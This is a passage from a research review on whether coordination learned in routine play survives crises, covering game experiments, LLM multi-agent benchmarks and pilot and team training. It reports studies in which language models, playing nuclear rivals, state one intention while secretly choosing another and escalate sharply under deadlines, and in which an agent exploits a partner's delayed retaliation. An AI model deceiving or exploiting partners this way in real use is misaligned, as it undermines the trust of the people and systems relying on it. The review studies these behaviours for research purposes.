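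Players in the changing games relied too heavily on experience from dissimilar games. After a round in which high numbers had done well, they chose higher numbers in the next, almost regardless of how similar the two rounds were. Varied practice worked in the stag hunts, where one principle suited every game. In the number games, the sensible choice depended on the version, and players didn't distinguish between versions well enough. An agent trained across many payoffs could make the same mistake, learning a level of caution that is right on average but wrong at both extremes.

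Practice may also speed up later learning without improving the first attempt. Cooper and Van Huyck cite a 1998 experiment by Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, in which people switched between versions of a guessing game. At first they did no better in the new version than beginners, but they improved faster. Faster learning is of little use in an emergency that allows only one attempt.

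### Growing a group slowly

Large groups can coordinate well if they start small. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from earlier experiments with the minimum game. In his version, players pick a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 always earns 30 cents. If the others choose only 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice when the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs that partner to be just over 50% likely to choose 7, but a player with eleven partners needs each to be about 94% likely to.

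The table gives the outcomes by the fifth round in the experiments Weber collected.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding a single person to a pair reduced the share of fully successful groups from 86% to 18%. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen leader encouraged the others to pick high numbers. Groups of eight to ten still failed, and their members blamed the leader.

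Weber started with two players and added others until there were twelve. In some sessions, newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew this. Several of these groups stayed above the minimum of 1, and at least one held at 7. None of the groups whose newcomers had not seen the history did better than 1, nor did any of the five groups that began with twelve players.

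A good precedent therefore survived the arrival of newcomers only when the newcomers knew about it and the existing members knew that they did. Weber's explanation is that an uninformed newcomer makes everyone less certain, including players who have coordinated perfectly so far. Two AI systems with a long record of working together could face the same difficulty when a third joins them, unless the third can read that record and the first two can tell that it has.

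Camerer and Knez saw the same effect on a smaller scale. They added a third person to each of four successful pairs and showed the newcomer the pair's history. All four trios then chose 7 in every round, whereas only one of seven groups that began as trios ended up doing so. They also report that, in other work by Weber, people who could control their group's growth tended to add members far too quickly. In a crisis, there may be no way to control growth, because everyone affected joins at once.

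Letting people choose their groups also helps. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players of a similar game could leave their group or merge with another. Large, fully successful groups formed in most of the communities studied. The first of these groups seemed to establish a norm of not panicking at an occasional low choice, and initial doubters changed their minds. A system that can decline an unreliable partner in everyday use may gain the same advantage, but drivers at a blocked junction cannot choose who else is there.

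### When cheating starts to pay

In all of these games, a player who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too. A crisis can remove that incentive, as when a shortage gives countries a reason to break an agreement to share supplies. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting, whatever the other does.

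Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by changing a single number. If both players cooperated, each earned 20 cents, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the defector earned *T*, the temptation payoff. In a single round, cooperating is better if the chance *p* that the other player cooperates satisfies

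$$20p > Tp + 10(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{10}{30-T}.$$

When *T* is 10, a player needs to be more than 50% sure the other will cooperate before cooperating makes sense, and when *T* is 15, more than 67%. The threshold reaches 100% when *T* is 20. Above 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a player has no reason to cooperate in a single round even if certain that the other will.

The experiment had 14 groups of ten students, and each student was paired with a random, anonymous member of their group in every round. A die roll after each round gave the sequence a 5 in 6 chance of continuing. In theory, this made cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection might spread through the group and eventually hurt the player who started it. Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, then about 30 of the other, and then returned to the first. The table gives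 the share of cooperative choices.

| Order of games | First game | Second game | First game again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (*T* = 10), then dilemma (*T* = 30) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (*T* = 30), then stag hunt (*T* = 10) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (*T* = 15), then dilemma (*T* = 25) | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (*T* = 25), then stag hunt (*T* = 15) | 10% | 63% | 12% |

Good coordination in the stag hunt did not carry over to the dilemma in any group. With the larger change in payoffs, 40% of the students who had cooperated almost perfectly in the stag hunt cooperated in the first round of the dilemma, which was no better than the 60% among students with no experience. Before that round, those of the experienced students whom the experimenters asked expected only about half of the others to cooperate, so the change in payoffs had immediately reduced their trust in people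 who had just spent half an hour cooperating with them.

Precedents of defection didn't last much better. Groups that had defected throughout the dilemma switched to almost complete cooperation as soon as *T* fell from 30 to 10. Duffy and Fehr identify two groups in which a precedent of defection did carry over, both with the smaller change in payoffs, but both cases are doubtful. One group defected in a stag hunt and then in the dilemma, but every group defected in the dilemma, whatever had happened before. The other defected in the dilemma and then in the stag hunt, but it might have defected there anyway, as the first group had.

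These results weaken the hope that a record of cooperation will protect against temptation, but they also suggest that a history of failure need not be permanent. In the journal version, Duffy and Fehr are slightly more cautious, concluding that payoffs "might" matter more than precedent.

### Why some precedents survived

Camerer and Knez found almost the opposite. Pairs of students played five rounds of a two-person minimum game, choosing numbers from 1 to 7, and nearly all settled on 7. The same pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers, in which 7 was the most cooperative choice and 1 was full defection. In the first round of the dilemma, 71% chose 7, compared with 15–30% of students who had played only the dilemma. The students also expected their partners to choose high numbers, so they were not just repeating 7 out of habit.

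The length of the games is unlikely to explain the difference. Duffy and Fehr's sequences averaged six rounds, close to Camerer and Knez's five. Duffy and Fehr's players also didn't know which round would be last, which in theory should have made cooperation easier, because players have less reason to cooperate as a known last round approaches.

The size of the temptation to defect doesn't explain the difference either. Defecting against a cooperator raised a player's earnings by about 29% in Camerer and Knez's game, from $2.10 to $2.70. It raised them by only 25% in the milder of Duffy and Fehr's two dilemmas, yet cooperation collapsed there. However, a player who cooperated alone earned nothing in Duffy and Fehr's dilemmas, compared with 90 cents in Camerer and Knez's game.

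The most plausible explanation is whether participants kept the same partner. In a fixed pair, a good record is evidence about the person whose choice matters, and that person can retaliate in the next round. Duffy and Fehr's students were paired anonymously and at random within a group of ten. Cooperating in the dilemma was worthwhile only if they could trust all nine others to keep cooperating. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all nine would was about 13%. The number of parties had mattered little in the stag hunt, where cooperation could be worthwhile within a single round, but it became decisive in the dilemma, where only the group's future behaviour could deter defection.

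Labels also mattered. When Camerer and Knez reduced the dilemma to three choices, numbered 1 to 3, only 50% began with the most cooperative one. Students who had played only that dilemma did so 29% of the time in their first set of rounds and 42% in their second, and the differences were not statistically significant. A history of choosing 7 is a much clearer guide when 7 is available again than when the cooperative choice is called 3. Duffy and Fehr used the same labels throughout, so labels can't explain the collapse they observed. However, they showed the two payoff tables in different colours, which made the change easy to notice.

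Cooper and Van Huyck's students coped with far bigger changes in labels. They had practised on 75 games with shifting positions and payoffs, while Camerer and Knez's students had played five rounds of one game. This fits the view that varied practice teaches people to look past surface details, but doesn't prove it, because Cooper and Van Huyck's later games also kept the incentive to cooperate.

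| Experiment | Change | Partners in the later game | Does cooperation still pay if others cooperate, in a single round? | Did good play carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 bet | Pairs to a minimum game for eight | Same group | Yes | No |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | Pairs to varied games for eight | Same group | Yes | Partly |
| Weber | Pair to a group of twelve | Growing group | Yes | In several groups, if newcomers saw the history |
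| Camerer and Knez | Minimum game to dilemma | Same partner | No | Yes, if the labels matched |
| Duffy and Fehr | Stag hunt to dilemma | Random members of the same group | No | No |

A 2006 experiment by Jordi Brandts and Cooper, summarised by Cooper and Van Huyck, shows that good play can survive a change in payoffs when cooperation remains worthwhile. Players began with a minimum game whose rewards strongly discouraged high choices. The experimenters then made high choices more rewarding, and later restored the original payoffs. Choices did not fall all the way back to their earlier level. The temporary incentives had given the players a shared experience of success, and some of its benefit lasted. Developers might use the same approach by letting systems establish a way of cooperating while mistakes do little harm.

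Temptation may be the hardest change to withstand. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020) separately varied three features of single-round dilemmas. Temptation reduced cooperation the most, partly because it made players expect less cooperation from each other. Risk, roughly what a player loses by cooperating alone, had no significant effect. Cat and Dog contains no temptation, since the players share every reward, so its arithmetic applies only to crises in which the parties still want the same thing.

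People who watch others under pressure may also learn to coordinate on a bad outcome. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel, 2003) studied *Friend or Foe*, a television show on which two contestants could share their winnings or try to take everything. If both tried to take everything, both left with nothing. Once contestants could watch earlier episodes, they played "friend" if they had reason to expect "friend" in return, and "foe" otherwise. Some groups, such as pairs of women, kept cooperating, but most others coordinated on mutual defection, and their winnings fell steeply.

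### Raising the stakes for language models

The students in these experiments took home what they earned. A language model gets its payoffs from the text of its instructions, and nothing happens to it if it loses 1,000 points. Raising the penalty in the payoff table changes the best choice. Describing the same points as lives may change what the model chooses, as rewording Cat and Dog did, even though the best choice stays the same. A test should vary the penalty and the wording separately. Otherwise, if a model grows more careful when a story about pets becomes one about a nuclear accident, it may be responding to the vocabulary instead of the risk.

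Large penalties don't guarantee caution either. Judging by their average score in Brittle Bridge, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast collapsed the bridge in about one in seven games. This result can't show whether Grok took the penalty into account, because the bridge might have collapsed even more often if the penalty had been smaller.

Cat and Dog offers a cleaner test if the model knows something about its partner. With a stranger, Alice should remove the wall whether the penalty is 10 or 100, so a model that always plays safe would pass without considering the stakes. The penalty matters when the partner has a good but imperfect record. The table gives the expected reward from using the light, while removing the wall always earns 5.

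| Chance that Bob reads the light correctly | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0: remove the wall | −45: remove the wall |
| 90% | 8: use the light | −1: remove the wall |
| 99% | 9.8: use the light | 8.9: use the light |

A model that weighs the stakes should change its choice only in the middle row. One that merely reacts to large numbers would also stop using the light in the bottom row, where using it is still better by almost 4 points. Repeating all six cases with the same payoffs but a more alarming story would show how much of the model's caution depends on the wording.

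## Deadlines, delays and overload

A crisis can also give agents less time to think, delay the messages between them, or make many of them need the same limited resource at once. Any of these can remove something that a learned way of coordinating depends on. Agents that settle misunderstandings by asking questions need time for several exchanges. Retaliation deters cheating only if it follows quickly. An agent that has learned to ask for help whenever it needs it depends on there being enough help for everyone who asks.

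### How many rounds a new code needs

Ad-Hoc Conventions, the repeated version of Cat and Dog, shows what lost exchanges can cost. Alice and Bob can build a code there by risking one guess in the first round. Over *n* rounds, with a penalty of *L* for a wrong guess, this earns on average

$$10n - 5 - \tfrac{L}{2}.$$

Revealing the answer every time earns 5*n*, so building a code is better only if

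$$n > 1 + \frac{L}{10}.$$

At the usual penalty of 10, the code is worth building if the game lasts more than two rounds. At a penalty of 60, the game must last more than seven. The code is therefore still worth building if a crisis only raises the penalty to 60 in a ten-round game, or only cuts the game to five rounds at the usual penalty. If a crisis does both, building the code earns 15 points on average and revealing the answer earns 25.

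### People in a hurry

People with less time to think are sometimes more cooperative. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2019), 185 students played four stag hunts, each with a different stranger, and saw no results until the end. Students with ten seconds for each choice chose the stag, the cooperative option, 62.85% of the time, compared with 52.32% for those without a time limit.

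At those rates, two hurried players would both choose the stag in about 40% of games, and two unhurried players in 27%. The hurried pair would still make different choices in 47% of games, against 50% for the unhurried pair. Haste made the best joint outcome more common but barely increased how often the players made the same choice.

The hurried students missed the time limit in 29 of their 352 choices, and the main analysis left these out. In an emergency, a late choice may be as bad as a wrong one. Even if all 29 count as failures, the hurried students chose the stag about 58% of the time, still more often than the others did.

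Belloc and colleagues interpret the result using the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people in a hurry rely on habits that usually work in daily life, while people with more time work out what suits the particular case. If this is right, routine experience carries over more strongly when people are rushed, whether or not it suits the new situation. The students' habits apparently favoured cooperation, but people used to being cheated might become less cooperative under the same time limit.

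Relying on habit could also make people slower to notice that the payoffs have changed. Choosing the stag made sense only if the partner was at least 62.5% likely to choose it too in one game, 75% in two others, and 87.5% in the fourth. In the working-paper version, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues report that hurried players responded less to these differences, and that the results came largely from less experienced participants. The stakes were only a few euros per game, so the experiment can't show how people would act if a mistake did serious harm.

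Evidence from other games is mixed. In a social dilemma, where each person gains by contributing less, *Contextualised strong reciprocity* found a small effect in the opposite direction, with average contributions of 6.20 under a five-second limit and 6.50 when people had time to deliberate. In the repeated games of *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, time pressure seemed to make no difference once players met the same partner again. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* reports that punishment made up 6.3% of decisions with time pressure and 6.5% without it, even though people took longer to punish than to cooperate or defect. Players in these games are tempted to be selfish, unlike those in a stag hunt, but the results give no more support to the assumption that haste reliably ruins cooperation.

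### Language models against a running clock

For language models, the world may also change while they compute a reply. Many tests hide this problem by pausing the game. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives the example of Mario walking into an enemy while the model is still computing whether to jump, and warns that scores from paused games may not predict performance in live ones.

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a shooting game. In the game's cooperative level, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and can't send messages. The game either paused until every agent had replied or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. The table gives team scores on a scale from 0 to 1, along with scores for a single agent on a similar level.

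| Player | Typical reply time | Team, paused | Team, 250 ms | Team, 40 ms | Alone, paused | Alone, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Simple rule-based bot | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

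Gemini was by far the best player in the paused game, but two smaller models did better than it when the clock was running, and the rule-based bot beat them all. The comparison of reply times slightly favours the smaller models, because they ran on a local chip while Gemini and GPT-5.4 replied over the internet.

Agents playing alone also did far worse, so much of the loss has nothing to do with coordination. The two slowest models in the table lost more in a team than alone. At the faster speed, Gemini kept about 17% of its paused score when playing alone and 5% in a team, and GPT-5.4 kept 32% and 6%. Of the two quicker models, Gemma kept about a third of its score either way, and Qwen kept slightly more in a team than alone.

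The game's design also magnifies the effect of slow replies, because each action lasts one step and the agent then stands still until its next reply arrives. With 40-millisecond steps, Gemini acted about once every 80 steps. Slow replies might harm performance much less if an agent could commit to a few seconds of movement at a time.

Having one model control all four characters improved coordination in the paused game. But each reply took about one and a half times as long, so at the faster speed instructions arrived too late and the advantage largely disappeared.

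A team in a real emergency would often need to talk as well. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with teams of two to eight agents that have different tools, speeds and ranges of vision. In one task, "prepare for a crisis", the agents must identify an approaching flood of lava, water or snow, gather suitable blocks and build a shelter before it reaches them, so that all of them survive.

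The researchers compared two ways of organising a team. In one, a central planner collected everyone's observations and assigned the work. In the other, the agents made proposals to one another, waited for replies and then acted. The table shows success rates for teams using GPT-5.1. The last column shows the rate for a hand-written program that receives full information about events, such as the type and speed of the flood.

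| Task | Central planner, paused → live | Negotiating agents, paused → live | Program with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a crisis | 42% → 15% | 24% → 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% → 5% | 54% → 0% | 80% |
| Fight a boss monster | 28% → 6% | 40% → 3% | 59% |

In the crisis task, the flood arrived after 44 seconds on average, while each call to the model took about 20. That left time for roughly two replies, so a proposal and an answer could use up all the available time. The negotiating agents kept less than a tenth of the success rate they had when the task was paused, while the central planner kept over a third. The gap between the paused planner and the hand-written program came instead from the planner's incomplete observations.

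Larger teams tended to do worse in the crisis task because they needed a bigger shelter and had more members to save. In the other two tasks, extra agents helped by getting more of the work done.

Every agent in a team ran on the same model and followed the same negotiation procedure. Systems from separate developers would face the same delays and might also have to agree on how to negotiate. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues varied how much routine practice the agents had, so their results show how a running clock affects a team but not whether earlier experience would have helped.

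Developers have several ways to reduce the delay. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares agents that react immediately with agents that plan, in games that continue while the agent reasons. *The World Won't Wait* explores letting a slow model guide a fast one without making the fast one wait. *SyncPlan* (2026) has a language model issue chains of actions to several agents, because repeated discussion is impractical in real time. Such plans can go out of date as the situation changes.

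These approaches favour decisions made in advance, which creates a problem for general coordination skill. Working out what an unfamiliar partner intends takes time, whereas an agent can apply a memorised convention immediately. Under a tight deadline, an agent that can do both may have to rely on the convention, even if with a few more seconds it would have recognised that the partner doesn't share the convention.

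### When the deadline changes the incentives

A deadline can also change behaviour without reducing the time available to think. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. Of the 21 games, 9 were open-ended and 12 had a deadline, which limited the number of turns but not the time the models had to think.

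The next table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour in open-ended games was a poor guide to its behaviour under a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale on which all-out nuclear war was the maximum, at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 in open-ended games, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900 in games with a deadline, which is above an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, so its open-ended games predicted how aggressive it would be under a deadline, but not its results.

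Opponents who relied on GPT-5.2's record predicted its actions wrongly. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for eighteen turns, Gemini noted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 habitually did less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which became all-out war under the game's random accident rule, which sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one.

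The evidence that the deadline caused these changes is suggestive at best. GPT-5.2's record of no wins in open-ended play comes from only four games. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, each with its own story and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Half of the deadline games also ended well before the last turn.

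The players were also rivals, and one side had to win and the other lose, so a surprise attack could be a sensible choice rather than a failure to coordinate. A known last turn matters to rivals partly because it removes the fear of retaliation. In Cat and Dog, Alice would gain nothing by deceiving Bob on the last turn, because they share the reward. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a deadline would stop a team with a common goal from coordinating. It does give developers a reason to test models both with and without deadlines, since open-ended games alone would have made GPT-5.2 look consistently restrained.

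### When replies arrive late

Some partners cooperate mainly because they expect retaliation if they don't. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested how slow replies affect such partnerships. Two copies of GPT-5-mini or two of Claude Sonnet 4 played a continuous 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting each second. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator.

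A change of strategy took effect, and became visible to the other player, only after a fixed delay. If one player defects and the other retaliates as soon as it finds out, the defector collects 2 extra points a second until the retaliation takes effect, which adds up to 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second delay. The instructions mentioned the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the other player.

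Exploitation, where one player defects while the other cooperates, became more common at delays of 5 and 10 seconds. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent mistook its partner's slow reply for tolerance. It wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again.

Exploitation became less common again at delays of 15 and 20 seconds, although the temptation to exploit was greater. Mutual cooperation fell at moderate delays and partly recovered at long ones, while mutual defection hardly changed. Both models showed this pattern.

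Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that moderate delays give agents a reason to defect while leaving enough time for repeated retaliation. Long delays strengthen the temptation to defect but slow the retaliation. They reproduced the U-shape with simple simulated players that usually copied their partner's last move. When the players didn't copy, they were more likely to defect the longer the delay was.

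The length of the game may also partly explain the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection made at the start takes effect after 20 seconds and the reply after 40, which leaves little time for anything else. The agents' histories covered only the last 15 seconds, so the original defection had dropped out by the time the reply arrived. Every agent was also assigned the same highly agreeable personality, which tended to return to cooperation. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only ten games at each delay.

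These results mean that shortening a long delay to a moderate one may not help, and may even make things worse. This doesn't make very slow communication safe. Nishimoto and colleagues also cite a mathematical result showing that players can sustain cooperation despite late information by waiting long enough before responding, though in a crisis there may not be time to wait.

### Too many requests at once

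Overload can occur even if every agent behaves as it did in normal times. If 100 agents share 20 helpers and each agent independently needs help 10% of the time, more than 20 agents will need help at once less than 0.1% of the time. If a crisis doubles each agent's need to 20% of the time, demand will exceed supply 44% of the time. Asking for help whenever it was needed worked well before the crisis only because there was spare capacity. The same can happen when a blackout prompts many driverless cars to request help from the same remote staff.

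Needs are rarely independent in a crisis, which makes overload more likely. If *N* agents each make a request with probability *p*, and any two agents' decisions have correlation *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost eleven times as large as it would be with no correlation. Agents that think alike do better in Cat and Dog, where they need to read a signal in the same way, but worse when a resource is scarce and some of them need to act differently from the rest.

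*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested overload directly. Three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two of them. They knew the number of players, the amount available and how many had made requests in recent rounds, but they couldn't communicate. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough or for holding back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

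With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, the rate would have been 31.25%. Coin tosses would also have earned more points than any other fixed request probability shared by all four agents, so the models' higher overload rates weren't simply a tradeoff for a better score. Four agents taking turns in pairs would do better still, using every unit without ever overloading the system.

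The difference between larger and smaller models is less certain, because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. The 72.5% figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Nearly all the agents in the four-player, large-model runs belonged to a group whose members contributed to an overload in an average of about 21% of rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, with at least three of the four agents making requests each time, the average agent would have contributed to an overload in more than half of all rounds.

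Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents made requests at the same time because they reasoned similarly. Their data also suggest a simpler cause, that many agents made requests too often. In groups of three "optimists" sharing one unit, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, yet they overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. Three "risk-averse" agents overloaded it in only 25% of rounds, about the same as if they had made requests at random at a rate matched to the supply. But when agents seldom made requests, their longest stretch without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds.

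To avoid overload, Mori and Johnson recommend that a language model set each agent's probability of making a request, and that a random draw then decide whether the agent makes one. Their experiments kept the supply fixed, so they didn't test whether agents would adjust to a change. If the supply fell from two units to one and four agents each kept making requests with a probability of one half, the overload rate would rise from 31% to 69%. Cutting that probability to one quarter would lower the rate to 26%, but only if the agents learned of the shortage in time.

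## What trained human teams do in unfamiliar emergencies

Pilots, soldiers and fire crews have to prepare for emergencies that nobody can list in advance, so researchers have tested trained people on problems they had not practised. This comes close to testing whether routine experience carries over to a crisis. People seem to cope better with a new version of a problem if they have practised several versions of it. There is much less evidence that a team can learn to reorganise itself after any kind of disruption.

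### Emergencies that pilots have rehearsed

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and must pass standardised checks, so they often know which problem is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams examined whether this practice still works when a rehearsed emergency takes an unfamiliar form. Fatal crashes had made the question urgent. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes several in which the pilots did not apply skills learned in training, and Kinney (2018) mentions accident reports in which pilots responded wrongly to well-practised events such as engine failures.

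Work by Casner and his colleagues suggests that skills learned from predictable scenarios are "brittle". They work well in situations like the tests but may fail in a real emergency, which is usually unexpected. Annemarie Landman and her colleagues saw a similar weakness when they surprised pilots with a stall, in which the wings suddenly lose lift. One pilot said he had formed a different "mental image" of the task and had to change it quickly, according to the news site PsyPost. Landman said it was still unclear how to train pilots for such moments. Her next study would compare predictable training with more varied training.

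### Practice that varies

In that comparison, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. They all practised the same failures, a dead engine or a faulty rudder, in 14 short runs that took about half an hour in total.

Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. The instructors told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots repeated each type of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. After each new failure, the instructors explained it and let them try again with changes to details such as the timing or the wind, before moving on to a different failure. During practice, this group generally took longer to identify what had gone wrong.

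The main test combined the failures in a way that neither group had faced. The right engine gradually lost power, the left engine faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land at an airport where they hadn't practised. The uneven thrust made the aircraft roll and turn, and below about 80 knots the controls could no longer fully counter a strong imbalance. A pilot who responded to low speed by adding power to the good engine therefore made the aircraft harder to control.

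| Result of the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power from the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

With ten pilots in each group, the true difference in the rate of successful landings could plausibly be from about 27 to 86 percentage points. Even the low end would be a large benefit from half an hour of practice, though the test came too soon afterwards to show whether it lasts. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, which may have taught them something extra, but the difference between the groups remained significant when they were excluded.

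Varied practice did not make the pilots noticeably better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the other group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. In the main test, the varied group was no quicker to name the failed engine either. Its members had apparently learned how power, speed and steering affect one another, which helped when the new problem depended on the same relationship.

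Cooper and Van Huyck's students similarly carried a principle from varied stag hunts into a different game. Unlike those students, each pilot worked alone, without even an air traffic controller to talk to. The pilot experiment is therefore evidence about how individuals adapt to a new situation, but it did not test whether a team could adapt together.

### Disrupting a team's routine

Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, studied teams that operated a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They compared three kinds of training.

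- In procedural training, a team practises one fixed way of coordinating.
- In cross-training, members learn one another's roles.
- In perturbation training, the trainers disrupt the team's usual way of coordinating, so that its members have to find another.

Suppose a navigator normally tells the pilot how fast to fly, and the trainers cut the link between them. The navigator could relay the speed through the camera operator instead. Practising only the usual procedure teaches a team who speaks to whom and when, but having to work around the break also gives them a reason to learn what information the pilot needs and who else could supply it.

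*Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that teams trained with disruptions performed significantly better under high workload. Teams that had practised a rigid procedure performed significantly worse in one of the later missions testing how well the training had lasted. The 2010 paper concludes that cross-training also helps teams adapt, but that disruption can make them more adaptive.

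The rigid and disrupted teams both practised coordinating, but only the disrupted teams had to practise changing how they did it. The contrast between them is some of the most direct evidence that varied practice teaches teams to re-coordinate and fixed practice does not.

It is less clear why disrupted training helped. Gorman and colleagues grouped rigid and disrupted training together as "process training", and found that teams trained in either way coordinated flexibly in the later missions. If the rigid teams became flexible too, flexibility alone can't explain the advantage of disruption. Perhaps the disrupted teams had learned which changes to their routine were worth making. Higher workload is also only one kind of emergency. The two papers describe a single experiment, so they don't confirm each other.

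Changing a team's members may also help it adapt. In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke gave teams "roadblocks" and observed how they coped. Mixed teams, whose members had no long history of working together, were more adaptive, a result the researchers call non-intuitive.

It also seems to conflict with Camerer and Knez's experiment, in which a good record with the same partner helped players keep cooperating when they were tempted to defect. The results may differ because a player in a prisoner's dilemma needs a reason to trust the other player, while members of an aircraft team already want the same result. A long history may therefore do less to build the team's trust and more to entrench its habits. Similarly, two AI systems that have worked together for months could cooperate better when their interests diverge but adapt less well when their usual method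 stops working.

Members of the mixed teams were strangers in some sense, but they all knew the same simulated task. In AI terms, they were more like agents from separate training runs of one method than ad hoc teammates of unknown design.

### Learning to work under stress

Other research deals with the pressure of an emergency. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, gave people stress training for one laboratory task and one kind of stress. They measured performance before and after the training, and again with a new source of stress or a new task. The benefits of the training remained in the new conditions.

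They explained this by distinguishing the surface features of training, such as the examples it uses, from its underlying principles. Learning to stay focused on a task amid loud noise might later help a person work under time pressure, because the same principle applies to both. This explanation fits both the varied group's success with uneven thrust and its lack of a clear advantage with the faulty speed indicator.

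*Stress Training Efficacy in an Aviation Context* (McClernon, 2009) describes an experiment in which twenty people who had never flown learned to steer a simulated aircraft. Half of them then practised ways of coping with stress and flew with one foot in water at 9 °C. The rest had a second ordinary practice session, so both groups spent the same time flying. In the final test, everyone flew with a foot in the cold water. The stress-trained group flew more accurately overall, mainly because they handled turns, climbs and descents better.

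Half the group had trained with the same source of stress used in the test, so this result shows that the training worked but not that it carried over. *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) provides stronger evidence of carryover. Novices trained in a simulator and were tested in a real aircraft, where the stress-trained group again did better. McClernon also cites a 1996 review of 37 studies, 67% of which found that stress training significantly improved performance, but that percentage doesn't measure the size of the improvements.

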